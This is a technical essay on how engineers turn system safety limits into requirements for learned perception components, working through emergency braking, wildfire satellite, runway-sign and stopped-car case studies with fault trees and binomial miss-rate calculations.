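Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, used the same approach to produce a complete safety case. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator, and its code, data and safety argument are all public. A radar tracks objects ahead. When it predicts a collision within four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second learned model, the anomaly check, compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects it if it is too different. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes both checks.

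The team kept the operational design domain as simple as they could: a single-lane country road on a clear day, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a car travelling at up to 70 km/h.

The system requirement is that SMIRK shall start emergency braking "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". The team's hazard analysis found two dangerous ways SMIRK could violate this requirement. It might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for something harmless, which could also be fatal because the driver can do nothing about it. The team wrote one ML requirement for each hazard. The first is that the component shall identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and the second is that it shall reject input that doesn't resemble the training data. The second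 already assumes a particular solution, the anomaly check.

They then set numerical limits. The table shows four of these limits and the results on the verification data, about 209,000 simulated images that the developers hadn't used.

| Quantity | Limit | Source of the limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | York guidance | 96.1% | 94.4% |
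| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | Earlier research | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | Earlier research | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame runs with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | Adapted from the crossing example | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component must also place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, another figure from the crossing example, and process at least 10 images a second. Borg and colleagues justify this rate by noting that a faster reaction would hardly shorten the total braking distance. At 70 km/h and 10 images a second, the car moves just under 2 metres between images.

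The paper doesn't explain the choice of 80 metres, but it fits the rest of the design, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. The separate limit within 50 metres is also useful, because a detector like B in the earlier example would fail it.

The limit on runs of misses fits SMIRK less well. In the crossing example, the camera took 30 images a second, so five frames lasted a sixth of a second. SMIRK's camera takes 10, so five frames last half a second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres. Gauerhof and colleagues had justified their limit partly by the frame rate, but SMIRK uses the same limit of one miss in five frames at a third of that rate.

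### What the SMIRK tests found

SMIRK does not meet all its requirements as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it does. The written requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of five-frame runs, but the test report applies a limit of 3% without explaining the change. The detector alone stays within the 1% limit but raises twice as many false alarms as permitted. Adding the anomaly check brings false alarms within their limit but increases repeated misses to 2.3%.

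The anomaly check removed 307 of the 330 false alarms within 80 metres, but it raised misses there from 210 to 2,972. Over all distances, about nine in ten of the extra misses involved the only adult man in the verification data, a construction worker. The developers had trained on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the check seems to have rejected detections of him because he looked different from them.

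This kind of error is worse than an ordinary miss because once the check rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter. A limit of one miss in five frames makes sense only if the system can recover from a single error, and SMIRK can't recover from a wrong rejection.

The 93% requirement is also flawed, because the team calculated the score by dividing correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Since almost 4% of the images within 80 metres showed nobody, a perfect detector would have scored about 96.3%. On a test set with 10% empty images, it would score 90% and fail.

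When a person was entering or leaving the picture, so that their box touched its edge, the detector and anomaly check together missed them 22% of the time. These cases make up only half a percent of the images, so they barely affect the overall score, but emergency braking is meant for situations like a person coming into view from the roadside. Borg and colleagues list these missed detections among the known weaknesses.

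Position was easy by comparison. The largest error was 12.8 cm, a quarter of what the requirement allows.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them, including four with the construction worker, and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which hit them at almost full speed. In the other, the car slowed from 40 km/h to 11 km/h before impact. Both outcomes satisfy the system requirement, which is only that SMIRK start braking.

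In 13 more encounters, a cone, cube, sphere or pyramid crossed the road, and SMIRK never braked for one. Slightly varying the speeds and distances didn't change the results. This is weak evidence that SMIRK avoids needless braking, because a real country road has deer and road signs, and the simulated road had only what the team put there.

### Where the argument rests on judgement

The safety case has to support the validity claim, which is that the ML requirements correctly restate the system requirement. Borg and colleagues support it with workshops and a Fagan inspection, a formal document review. Each reviewer first reads alone with a checklist, the group then compares findings, and the reviewers later confirm that each problem has been fixed. The inspection led the team to add requirements that the component identify pedestrians whatever their size or appearance. But the reviewers came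 from the organisations that built SMIRK, and a review can't establish that 93% is enough.

The simulated encounters don't establish it either, because the one detector tested performed far better than most of its limits required. The requirements would also accept a detector that misses 7% of the people within 50 metres, and the simulations provide no evidence about such a detector.

Other choices also relied on judgement. The team reasonably took the four-second trigger from an earlier braking system and checked it against braking distances. They required predicted and true boxes to overlap with an intersection over union of at least 0.5, a threshold they chose by looking at and discussing examples. Under their scoring, a box below this threshold counts as a false alarm but not as a miss, even when it covers part of a real pedestrian. Many of the remaining "false alarms" were loosely drawn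 boxes around distant children, for whom the car should brake anyway.

The team calculated one setting, the detector's confidence threshold, from a requirement. They set it at 0.448 because that gave a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on images held back during development. On the next set of images, which contained cones and spheres for the first time, the rate was 0.42%. The calculation was sound, but the 0.1% rate held only for objects like those in the images used to set the threshold.

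### A satellite that looks for wildfires

The same steps work outside road traffic. University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* describes a small satellite that would detect fires on board and alert the emergency services. The service has four safety requirements:

- It shall locate a visible active fire to within 200 metres.
- It shall inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting.
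- It shall identify 95% of the visible active fires that its instrument captures in the area of interest.
- It shall raise false alarms no more often than the current alert service.

The engineers assigned the requirements on location, detection and false alarms to the model, and kept the three-hour limit at system level. A single satellite might not pass over a fire for many hours, so meeting the limit depends on how many satellites are in orbit, which training the model can't change.

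The location requirement is the most clearly derived figure in this section. The model marks the pixels it classifies as on fire, and each pixel covers 30 metres of ground. The ML requirement is that every marked point lies less than 6 pixels, or 180 metres, outside the real fire. That leaves 20 metres for other errors, such as errors in measuring where the satellite is pointing, although the guidance doesn't mention this margin.

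The engineers set a limit of 52 false alarms a month, the figure they give for NASA's fire alert service. This is a sensible way to set a limit when nobody can calculate a tolerable one, because the new service would then produce no more false alarms than the one people already rely on. The comparison holds only if both figures cover the same area, which the guidance doesn't specify.

Restating the detection requirement for the model changed its meaning. A "visible active fire" became a fire that meets a published set of sensor conditions for Landsat images. The developer can compute whether those conditions are met, but failing to detect a real fire that doesn't meet them no longer counts as a miss.

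On labelled test data, the model found 99.2% of fires and raised no false alarms. But an algorithm had generated the labels, and the engineers think some of them mark fires where there were none. A model that repeats the algorithm's mistakes would look perfect on such data. False alarms occurred later, for example over central Tokyo, and the engineers concluded that the system shouldn't operate in built-up areas like that.

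The model also can't tell a wildfire from a controlled fire or another source of intense heat. The engineers left that judgment to an expert on the ground, who receives a compressed image from the satellite with each alert. No expert reviews SMIRK's detections, because there is no time for this when a car is four seconds from a collision.

### What engineers in industry report

These examples come from researchers who had time to write everything down. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) asked people in the car industry how they write requirements. They held seven interviews, mostly in groups, with 19 people from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. The interviewees included safety engineers, testers, product owners and machine-learning engineers. The researchers sorted the transcripts by theme and discussed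 the results at a workshop with about 20 people, many of them interviewees.

Breaking requirements down came up in every interview. The usual method for doing this works until it reaches the learned component. One participant described starting from a limit of one collision in a billion hours and dividing it among the parts of the system. A second participant could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precise the labels had to be, because that depends on how the software works. The developers then have to make a second translation, and with so many translations, the second participant said, "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere".

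Some participants had given up working from the top down. One described starting with rough requirements and learning from road tests how the car should behave. This may well be a good way to build a car, but it weakens the safety argument, because if the team adjusts the requirement to fit behaviour it has already seen, meeting the requirement is no longer independent evidence that the behaviour is safe.

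Participants also struggled with the thresholds. One asked whether a recall of 100% would be good enough if precision were only 50%. Participants couldn't reveal their companies' actual targets because these were confidential, so the study can't show whether companies derive their targets any better than the targets in published examples were derived.

Even a well-derived number can go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) use "requirements debt" to mean the backlog that builds up when requirements are incomplete, inconsistent or outdated and nobody fixes them. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each between March and June 2025. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, with good agreement.

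They found that models and sensors change faster than their documentation. After retraining, the written accuracy thresholds and acceptance criteria may no longer match what the model does, and new versions arrive before anyone has finished checking the old ones. One machine-learning engineer's main requirement was that any loss of performance be justified by a more important gain elsewhere. That rule is sensible for improving a product, but it doesn't enforce each safety limit. A model could get worse at detecting children and still pass because it got better at detecting cars.

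Both studies draw largely on the Swedish car industry, and some of the same companies appear in both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated samples would be. Both also rely on engineers' accounts of their work, and neither measures how often an unsafe model has passed because of an outdated threshold. The mechanism is plausible, though, because Saeeda and Abraham report that each sensor upgrade changes figures such as resolution and range, on which the perception requirements depend. If a new camera halves the width of ground that each pixel covers, a five-pixel limit on position error becomes twice as strict even though nobody has edited the requirement.

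## From a failure rate per flight to a miss rate per image: runway signs

The teams in the pedestrian examples mostly borrowed or asserted their limits on missed frames. Aviation engineers can try to calculate such a limit because they start from a permitted failure rate for each aircraft function. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center does this for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. Pai starts from a failure rate per flight hour and ends with the share of images in which a neural network may miss the sign.

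### Safety objectives and assurance levels

Aircraft engineers first list the ways each function can fail and rate the worst credible effect of each failure. They then set a quantitative safety objective, an upper limit on the failure's average probability. This limit is lower for failures with worse effects. The US Federal Aviation Administration has used this principle for decades, and its *System Design and Analysis* (1988) calls it a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between probability and severity.

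A minor failure slightly reduces safety margins, makes passengers uncomfortable or gives the crew a little more work. It may happen at most once per 1,000 flight hours on average (10⁻³ per flight hour). Pai takes that figure from the FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), which describes one acceptable way to comply with the rules for smaller aircraft, though manufacturers may propose another.

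For conventional systems, engineers apply these limits only to hardware. Software gets a development assurance level (DAL) instead, which determines how rigorously developers must find and remove mistakes. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Minor failures correspond to level D.

A learned model doesn't fit this division well. It is software, but even careful developers expect it to get some of its inputs wrong. Pai therefore expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a numerical limit. He notes that the European guidance published so far doesn't explain how to derive a requirement on the model from that limit.

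### The warning system

A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead, and a neural network looks for a No Entry sign in each image. A simple rule then combines the network's outputs over several images to determine whether there is a sign. If so, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the alert.

The alert counts as a minor function because the pilots are already looking for signs, and the system helps only if they are distracted. The same network would face stricter rules in another role. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a set of slides by the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, puts a runway sign detector at level D if it only assists the pilot, at level C if it can also make emergency stops that the pilot can override, and at level A or B if the aircraft taxis by itself. The derivation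 for the alert therefore can't justify letting the same system apply the brakes.

A group at the Technical University of Munich designed the original system. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) used two dissimilar networks to reach level C for an earlier sign detector. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) contains the safety assessment that Pai adapts. Pai's version has a single chain of components, so any one failure can disable the alert. He argues that this makes the requirements conservative, because a design with a backup could allow each part to fail more often.

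### The fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. An OR gate joins causes that can each produce the failure alone, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. Engineers can work up the tree to check that the parts are reliable enough, or down it to divide the permitted failure rate among them.

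The failure at the top of Pai's tree is an alert that sounds when it shouldn't or stays silent when it should sound. Either the cockpit warning system or the controller can cause this. The controller can go wrong because the learned component (the network and the rule that combines its outputs) reports a sign that isn't there or misses one that is.

The tree assigns a probability to the learned component's errors, as if they were hardware failures. This departs from standard practice, which leaves mistakes in conventional software out of the calculation and controls them through assurance levels. Pai defends the departure by arguing that a model has a long-run error rate, which the tree can use like any other probability.

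The top failure may occur at most 10⁻³ times per flight hour. The earlier assessment assumes that an average flight lasts four hours, so the limit is 4 × 10⁻³ per flight. It allocates a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to missed signs, and Pai keeps that allocation. The assessment also assumes that an average flight encounters two No Entry signs, so the allowed miss rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one in 5,000.

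Pai describes this last figure as a limit per flight or per taxi operation, but dividing by two signs makes it a limit per sign. An engineer who applied it to a whole flight with two signs would allow only 10⁻⁴ for each sign.

### Why there are 12 images

The system has to recognise the sign early enough for the aircraft to stop. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and can decelerate at up to 6 metres per second squared. The pilot takes three seconds to react. The network has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away.

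Pai takes the number of images from the earlier assessment without repeating the derivation, but these figures are enough to reconstruct it. The aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 metres while it brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign. At ten images a second, that allows 12 images.

The requirements for the network apply only where the aircraft can brake as hard as the calculation assumes. If it could brake at only 3 metres per second squared, for example on a slippery taxiway, it would need 86 metres to react and stop from full taxiing speed. That would leave no time for even one image, so even a perfect detector couldn't help.

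### From 12 images to one

The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails to confirm the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the binomial formula gives the probability of this failure:

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

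Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images contain the misses.

Suppose p is 0.1. Each arrangement of 7 misses and 5 detections has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. There are 792 arrangements, so the probability of exactly 7 misses is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the probabilities of 8 to 12 misses brings the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the safety objective allows.

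| Miss rate per image | Probability of failing to confirm a sign | Roughly one sign in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 |
| 0.124 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 260 |

The system just meets its target at a miss rate of 0.124 (the exact solution is very slightly lower). The network can miss almost one image in eight and the system will still miss only one sign in 5,000, because a failure takes seven misses in the same 12 images. For the same reason, a target 100 times stricter, one missed sign in 500,000, would only lower the limit on the network by about half, to about 0.06. These figures assume that misses are independent, which Pai concedes is not true of consecutive video images.

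The confirmation rule also affects the limit. If the system needed 7 detections, the network could miss at most 8.3% of images, and if it needed only 5, about 17%. Pai reads slightly higher values, 8.7% and 17.7%, from a graph. At those rates the system would miss more signs than the target allows, so an engineer using either rule should calculate the limit from the formula rather than read it from the graph.

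### The requirements that follow

Pai keeps the rule of 6 detections and sets the network's miss rate at 0.1, which leaves some margin below 0.124. He writes ten requirements, some of which restate a miss rate as a detection rate. The table combines the main ones.

| Part | Requirement | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Learned component | Fail to confirm fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs | Fault tree |
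| Confirmation rule | Confirm a sign after at least 6 detections in 12 images | Chosen with the binomial formula |
| Network, in use | Generalisation error of at most 0.124 | Highest miss rate that meets the target |
| Network, per image | Miss rate of at most 0.1 | Chosen below 0.124 to leave a margin |
| Network, in testing | Recall of at least 0.9 | The same miss rate, restated |

Generalisation error is the model's expected error on new inputs of the kind it will receive in use. Developers estimate it from test data, because measuring it exactly would require every image the aircraft might film. A network that scores 0.9 in testing could do slightly worse in service. The gap between 0.1 and 0.124 allows for that, provided the test set is large enough.

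This argument is much stronger than the expert reviews behind SMIRK's limits. If the assumptions hold, any network with a miss rate of at most 0.1 meets the safety objective, so the restated requirement is sufficient. The limit of 0.124 is nearly equivalent to the objective, because with 12 images and a threshold of 6, a network that exceeds this limit also fails to meet the objective.

Pai limits the network's true miss rate to 0.1 and its generalisation error to 0.124. These are the same quantity in his setting, so the second, looser limit adds nothing. It would make more sense to limit the miss rate measured in testing to 0.1 and the true miss rate to 0.124.

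Another requirement limits the "tolerable miss ratio", the share of misses in a run of 12 images, to 0.187. Pai calculates this limit by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses and dividing by 12. If the limit applies to every run, it allows only two misses per run, although the confirmation rule tolerates six, and a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would break it in about 11% of runs. If the limit applies to the long-run average, it is looser than the 0.1 the network already has to meet. The derivation doesn't need this requirement under either reading.

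### Why generalisation error equals failure probability

A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer. According to Pai, it can still have a probability of failure because the randomness comes from the images. Nobody knows which image the camera will capture next, and some images lead the network to a wrong answer.

Suppose a network detects every sign in clear images, which make up 90% of the sign images it receives, but misses every sign in images with glare (7%) or taken through a wet lens (3%). Its response to each image is fixed, but the probability that it misses the sign in the next sign image is 10%.

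Machine-learning developers arrive at the same figure from a different direction. They use a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each answer, and define the generalisation error as the expected penalty over the inputs the model will meet. The zero-one loss gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The generalisation error is then

Σ (penalty for image x) × (probability of image x), summed over all images

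Each image the network gets wrong adds its probability to the sum, and each image it gets right adds zero, so the sum equals the probability that the network gets an image wrong. In the example, this is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.1. Pai proves that the sum equals this probability for models that choose between two answers.

The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it lets the developer treat the safety engineer's requirement as a limit on generalisation error. The fault tree and confirmation rule give a maximum failure probability of 0.124 per image, and the developer can use standard machine-learning methods to estimate whether the network meets that limit.

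The number must refer to the same images and the same penalty on both sides. Developers usually train networks with other loss functions, which also depend on the network's confidence, and the theorem doesn't apply to those values. Pai considers only images that contain a sign. Suppose a developer instead tests on ordinary taxiing footage in which 2% of images show a No Entry sign, and the network misses half of those but gets everything else right. Its error over all the footage is 1%, far below 12.4%, but with a miss rate of 0.5, the system would fail to confirm about 39% of signs.

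*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) uses "error" for a wrong answer and "failure" for a complete loss of the component's ability to do its job, so one missed image is only an error. Pai calls the miss a failure of the model, but he too treats the component as having malfunctioned only after seven misses. The confirmation rule connects single misses to a malfunction of the component, so the disagreement here is mostly about words.

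*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) also uses a hazard assessment and a fault tree to assign a failure probability to a learned function. According to the paper, the European regulator, EASA, considers an estimate of that probability necessary for certification but also expects other evidence of the model's performance.

### Corrections to the earlier assessment

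Dmitriev and colleagues allowed the network to miss the sign in 19% of images and confirmed a sign after 5 detections instead of 6. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution with little justification, although they acknowledged that a binomial one would be more precise.

The binomial formula shows that their limit is too loose. With a miss rate of 0.19 and a threshold of 5, the probability of failing to confirm a sign is 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target. That probability equals the allocation before it was halved for two signs per flight, though this may be a coincidence.

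The Poisson distribution probably didn't make the limit too loose. It approximates the binomial well when there are many trials and each has a small chance of a miss. With only 12 images and a miss rate near 0.2, it overestimates the chance of many misses. A straightforward Poisson calculation for 8 or more misses gives about 2.5 × 10⁻³, more than ten times the target, so it would have led to a stricter limit.

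Pai also corrects the fault tree. Dmitriev and colleagues equated a missing alert with a loss of the alert function. But the alert can fail to sound while every part of the system is running, because the network didn't recognise the sign. A self-test could detect a loss of power or a broken data link, but not a missed sign. Pai therefore classifies a missing alert as a malfunction, alongside an alert that sounds for no reason.

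Pai also moves the confirmation rule from the controller into the learned component. The earlier assessment called the rule "tracking", but it only counts detections and doesn't follow a sign from one image to the next. Moving it makes clear which part has to meet the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai makes all these corrections without changing the allocated figures, so that readers can compare the two results.

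### False alarms and other omissions

Pai assumes that the camera works, is correctly calibrated and shows the scene faithfully, and that no images are corrupted or arrive out of order. A real safety assessment would have to cover these faults separately. If mud on the lens hides the sign, all 12 images are useless, however low the miss rate is on clean images.

He also leaves out robustness to disturbed or unusual images. He suggests including it in the generalisation error in future work by dividing the permitted error into two parts. If disturbed images were allowed 0.04 of the 0.124, all other misses would have to stay within 0.084. He doesn't yet have a way to decide how large each part should be.

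Another assumption is that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. Airports have many other signs, and a network that mistakes one of them for a No Entry sign may well do so in most images of that sign. Six wrong detections would then be enough to cause a false alert. The derivation sets no limit on such errors because it covers only situations with a real No Entry sign. Pai acknowledges that this makes the current requirements too optimistic, and plans to extend the model to false detections and wrong classifications.

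The limit on false detections would probably have to be much stricter than the limit on misses, because the aircraft spends far more time away from No Entry signs than near them. As an invented example, ten minutes of taxiing at ten images a second contains 500 separate runs of 12 images. If the network wrongly reported a sign in 10% of images, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alert would be about 24%. For that chance to fall to 2 × 10⁻⁴, the same figure as for missed signs, the network could wrongly report a sign in at most about 3% of images.

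## From crashes to missed frames: a stopped car ahead

Pai's calculation covers one function in one situation, an aircraft taxiing towards a sign. A car can crash in many situations, and an error that causes a crash in one may be harmless in another. Salay and colleagues' template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), therefore divides its limit on crashes among situations, viewing conditions and types of error until it reaches error rates for single frames.

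### One obstacle on a straight road

A year earlier, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) made a simpler calculation of this kind in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*. They consider a car that drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road on which stationary objects occasionally appear. In each frame, the perception system estimates the distance to the nearest object. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the car brakes as hard as it can until it stops. The threshold is longer than the braking distance, so the system has several frames to trigger the brakes in time.

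The car hits an object only if the system overestimates the distance in every one of those frames. The chance of that can't be higher than the chance of an overestimate in the frame where one is least likely, so

collisions per km ≤ objects per km × lowest failure probability of any frame

This holds however strongly the errors in successive frames depend on each other. If there is less than one object per 100 km and the chance of failure in one of the frames is below 1 in 1,000, the car has less than one collision per 100,000 km on average.

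The calculation also reduces the amount of testing needed. For a target of one collision per million kilometres, Vaicenavicius and colleagues require both factors to be below 1 in 1,000, with 90% confidence overall. If both true values are half their limits, about 16,000 test samples and 26,500 km of road data would give each test an 80% chance of success. Showing the same thing by driving alone would take 2.3 million km without a collision.

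To prove that a car is unsafe, engineers need a lower bound on collisions instead. Vaicenavicius and colleagues get one by assuming that errors in different frames are independent, which is the most optimistic assumption they consider reasonable. This bound can be far below the upper bound. If the system has ten frames and a 1% chance of failing in each, the chance of hitting an object is at most 1% and at least 10⁻²⁰. For many systems, engineers therefore can't use this analysis to prove that the car is safe or that it is unsafe.

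Vaicenavicius and colleagues present this as a teaching example. It assumes that one good frame is enough to stop the car and that needless braking does no harm. In a real car, the planner may release the brakes if the detector loses the object again, so engineers have to consider sequences of errors.

### Pairing a scenario with a sequence of errors

ISCaP does this with hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern describes a scenario in which a wrong action by the car causes a crash, and the sequences of errors that would trigger that action. In one example, the car is waiting to turn left at a junction while another car approaches. The wrong action is turning too early, which the car might do if its detector misses the oncoming car for long enough or misjudges its position or speed.

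The probability of a crash that fits a given pattern is the product of three factors:

- **Exposure:** the probability that the scenario occurs.
- **Misperception rate:** the probability that one of the error sequences occurs, given the scenario.
- **Crash rate:** the probability that a crash follows, given the scenario and the errors.

The bound on all crashes from perception errors is then

crash probability ≤ Σ (exposure × misperception rate × crash rate) + residual

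where the sum runs over all patterns. The crash probability is per frame, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen frame shows the car crashing because of earlier perception errors. Likewise, exposure is the chance that a randomly chosen frame is the last one of such a scenario. Salay and colleagues define an extra pattern wherever two patterns overlap, so that the sum counts each crash once. Counting a crash twice would make the bound looser, but it would still be valid.

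The residual covers crashes that fit none of the patterns. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on a US government list of pre-crash scenarios, which accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. That would leave 0.6%, but this figure comes from human drivers and probably doesn't apply to automated cars, because a learned detector makes mistakes that people rarely make.

Of the three factors, the misperception rate depends most directly on the detector. It is hard to measure because a good detector rarely produces a dangerous sequence. Salay and colleagues therefore split it by viewing condition, such as rain, lighting or the number of objects in the scene:

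misperception rate = Σ (misperception rate in the condition × share of the condition)

The chosen conditions affect what the detector sees without restricting how the car moves, so perception specialists can work on the conditions while other engineers analyse the car's motion.

The last step expresses the probability of a sequence in terms of error rates for single frames. The formula can differ between conditions. Raindrops may cause errors that are independent from one frame to the next, but a car with an unusually reflective surface may cause the same error in every frame.

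### The necessity claim

The bound is valid only if perception errors can't cause a crash unless one of the listed error sequences occurs. Salay and colleagues call this the necessity claim. If the engineers overlook a dangerous sequence, the bound leaves out the crashes that sequence causes, and testing the detector against the listed sequences won't reveal the omission.

However, a pattern may include harmless sequences. Engineers can account for them by using a crash rate below 1, or they can set the crash rate to 1 and accept a requirement that is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

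Salay and colleagues propose two kinds of evidence for the claim. One is a systematic safety analysis, such as a fault tree or a table that lists how each part can fail and what happens next. The other is simulation, in which engineers run randomly chosen drives through the scenario and check that every crash contains the pattern. A single crash without the pattern disproves the claim, but finding none is weaker evidence, because the sequence that leads to such a crash might be too rare to have come up.

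### Fourteen missed frames

The case study covers one pattern, a stopped car ahead. The detector is PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in laser scans, and the test data come from KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany. The operational design domain is a small city in daylight and clear summer weather, which matches the data. The car travels at up to 40 km/h, and the detector processes 10 frames a second.

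In normal operation, the car starts braking gently about 35 metres from the stopped car and comes to rest 4 metres behind it. The wrong action is to interrupt the braking for too long. Salay and colleagues conclude from physics and simulation that the shortest interruption that can cause a crash lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car.

The paper's figures for the car's braking and acceleration are enough to check this. At 19.65 metres, the car has slowed to 7.9 metres per second. If it then accelerates as hard as it can for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left. It needs 15.4 metres to stop with emergency braking, so if it accelerated for slightly longer, it could no longer avoid a crash. The result is specific to this vehicle, whose emergency braking of 2.86 metres per second squared is weak.

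Short gaps can be dangerous in other situations too. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car on a highway that stopped detecting the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle ahead reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking started 0.6 seconds late on average.

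At 10 frames a second, a gap of 0.48 seconds takes 5 frames. The tracker keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it in 9 consecutive frames, so a dangerous gap requires at least 14 misses. Salay and colleagues define the pattern as 14 or more misses of the car ahead during the approach, consecutive or not. This includes harmless cases, such as two separate runs of 9 misses, but they set the crash rate to 1, which treats every case as a crash.

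The longest approach takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. With a miss rate of p per frame and independent misses, the binomial formula from the runway example gives

P(14 or more misses) = Σ C(55, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 14 to 55

An earlier version of this formula in the paper starts the sum at 1 instead of 14. That would give the chance of at least one miss, which is about 98% even in normal scenes. Starting at 14 reproduces the published results, so the 1 is evidently a misprint.

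Salay and colleagues tested the detector on KITTI frames that show a car ahead, whether moving or stopped. They expected more misses in crowded scenes, which they defined as scenes with more than 10 objects within 40 metres.

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on miss rate (99% confidence) | 0.067 | 0.110 |
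| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to misperception rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to a misperception rate of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. For exposure, Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped car at every junction, once every 500 metres. At 40 km/h it travels 1.11 metres per frame, so the exposure is 1.11 / 500, or about 0.0022. Multiplying the misperception rate by the exposure gives a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. Salay and colleagues leave the residual open because they analyse only one pattern.

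### Why crowded scenes dominate the bound

Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the bound because their sample is small, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. There were three misses in 67 frames, and the allowance for sampling error raises the miss rate from 4.5% to 11%. Under the binomial formula, that increase makes 14 or more misses almost 20,000 times more likely.

Salay and colleagues note that crowded scenes dominate the bound but don't trace this to the sample size. If they had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the bound for the whole case study would have been about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, a ninth of the published figure. They recommend using the bounds to decide where to improve a detector. A developer who followed this advice here might retrain the detector for crowded scenes, although the obvious first step would be to collect more test data.

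The published bound for crowded scenes is also too low. Salay and colleagues use a normal approximation, which is unreliable with only three misses. An exact calculation at the same confidence gives an upper limit of about 0.154 instead of 0.110. The final bound then rises to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per frame, 16 times the published one.

Even the published bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame allows a high crash rate, because a car processes so many frames. At 10 frames a second, it allows about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 126 hours. At 40 km/h, that is one crash every 5,000 km, or roughly 320 per million miles. Bloomfield and colleagues give a rate of about 2 per million miles for conventional vehicles in the USA. The true crash rate could be far lower than the bound, but the case study doesn't show that a car with this detector is acceptably safe.

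The amount of data needed depends on what counts as a separate observation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that estimating failure rates for reliable components takes large amounts of data. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) point out that frames from one recorded drive show much the same objects and road, so they count each recording, rather than each frame, as one observation. They tested PointPillars detectors on KITTI and nuScenes to see whether the share of wrong detections stayed within limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Neither dataset had enough recordings to show that a detector met even the 1% limit.

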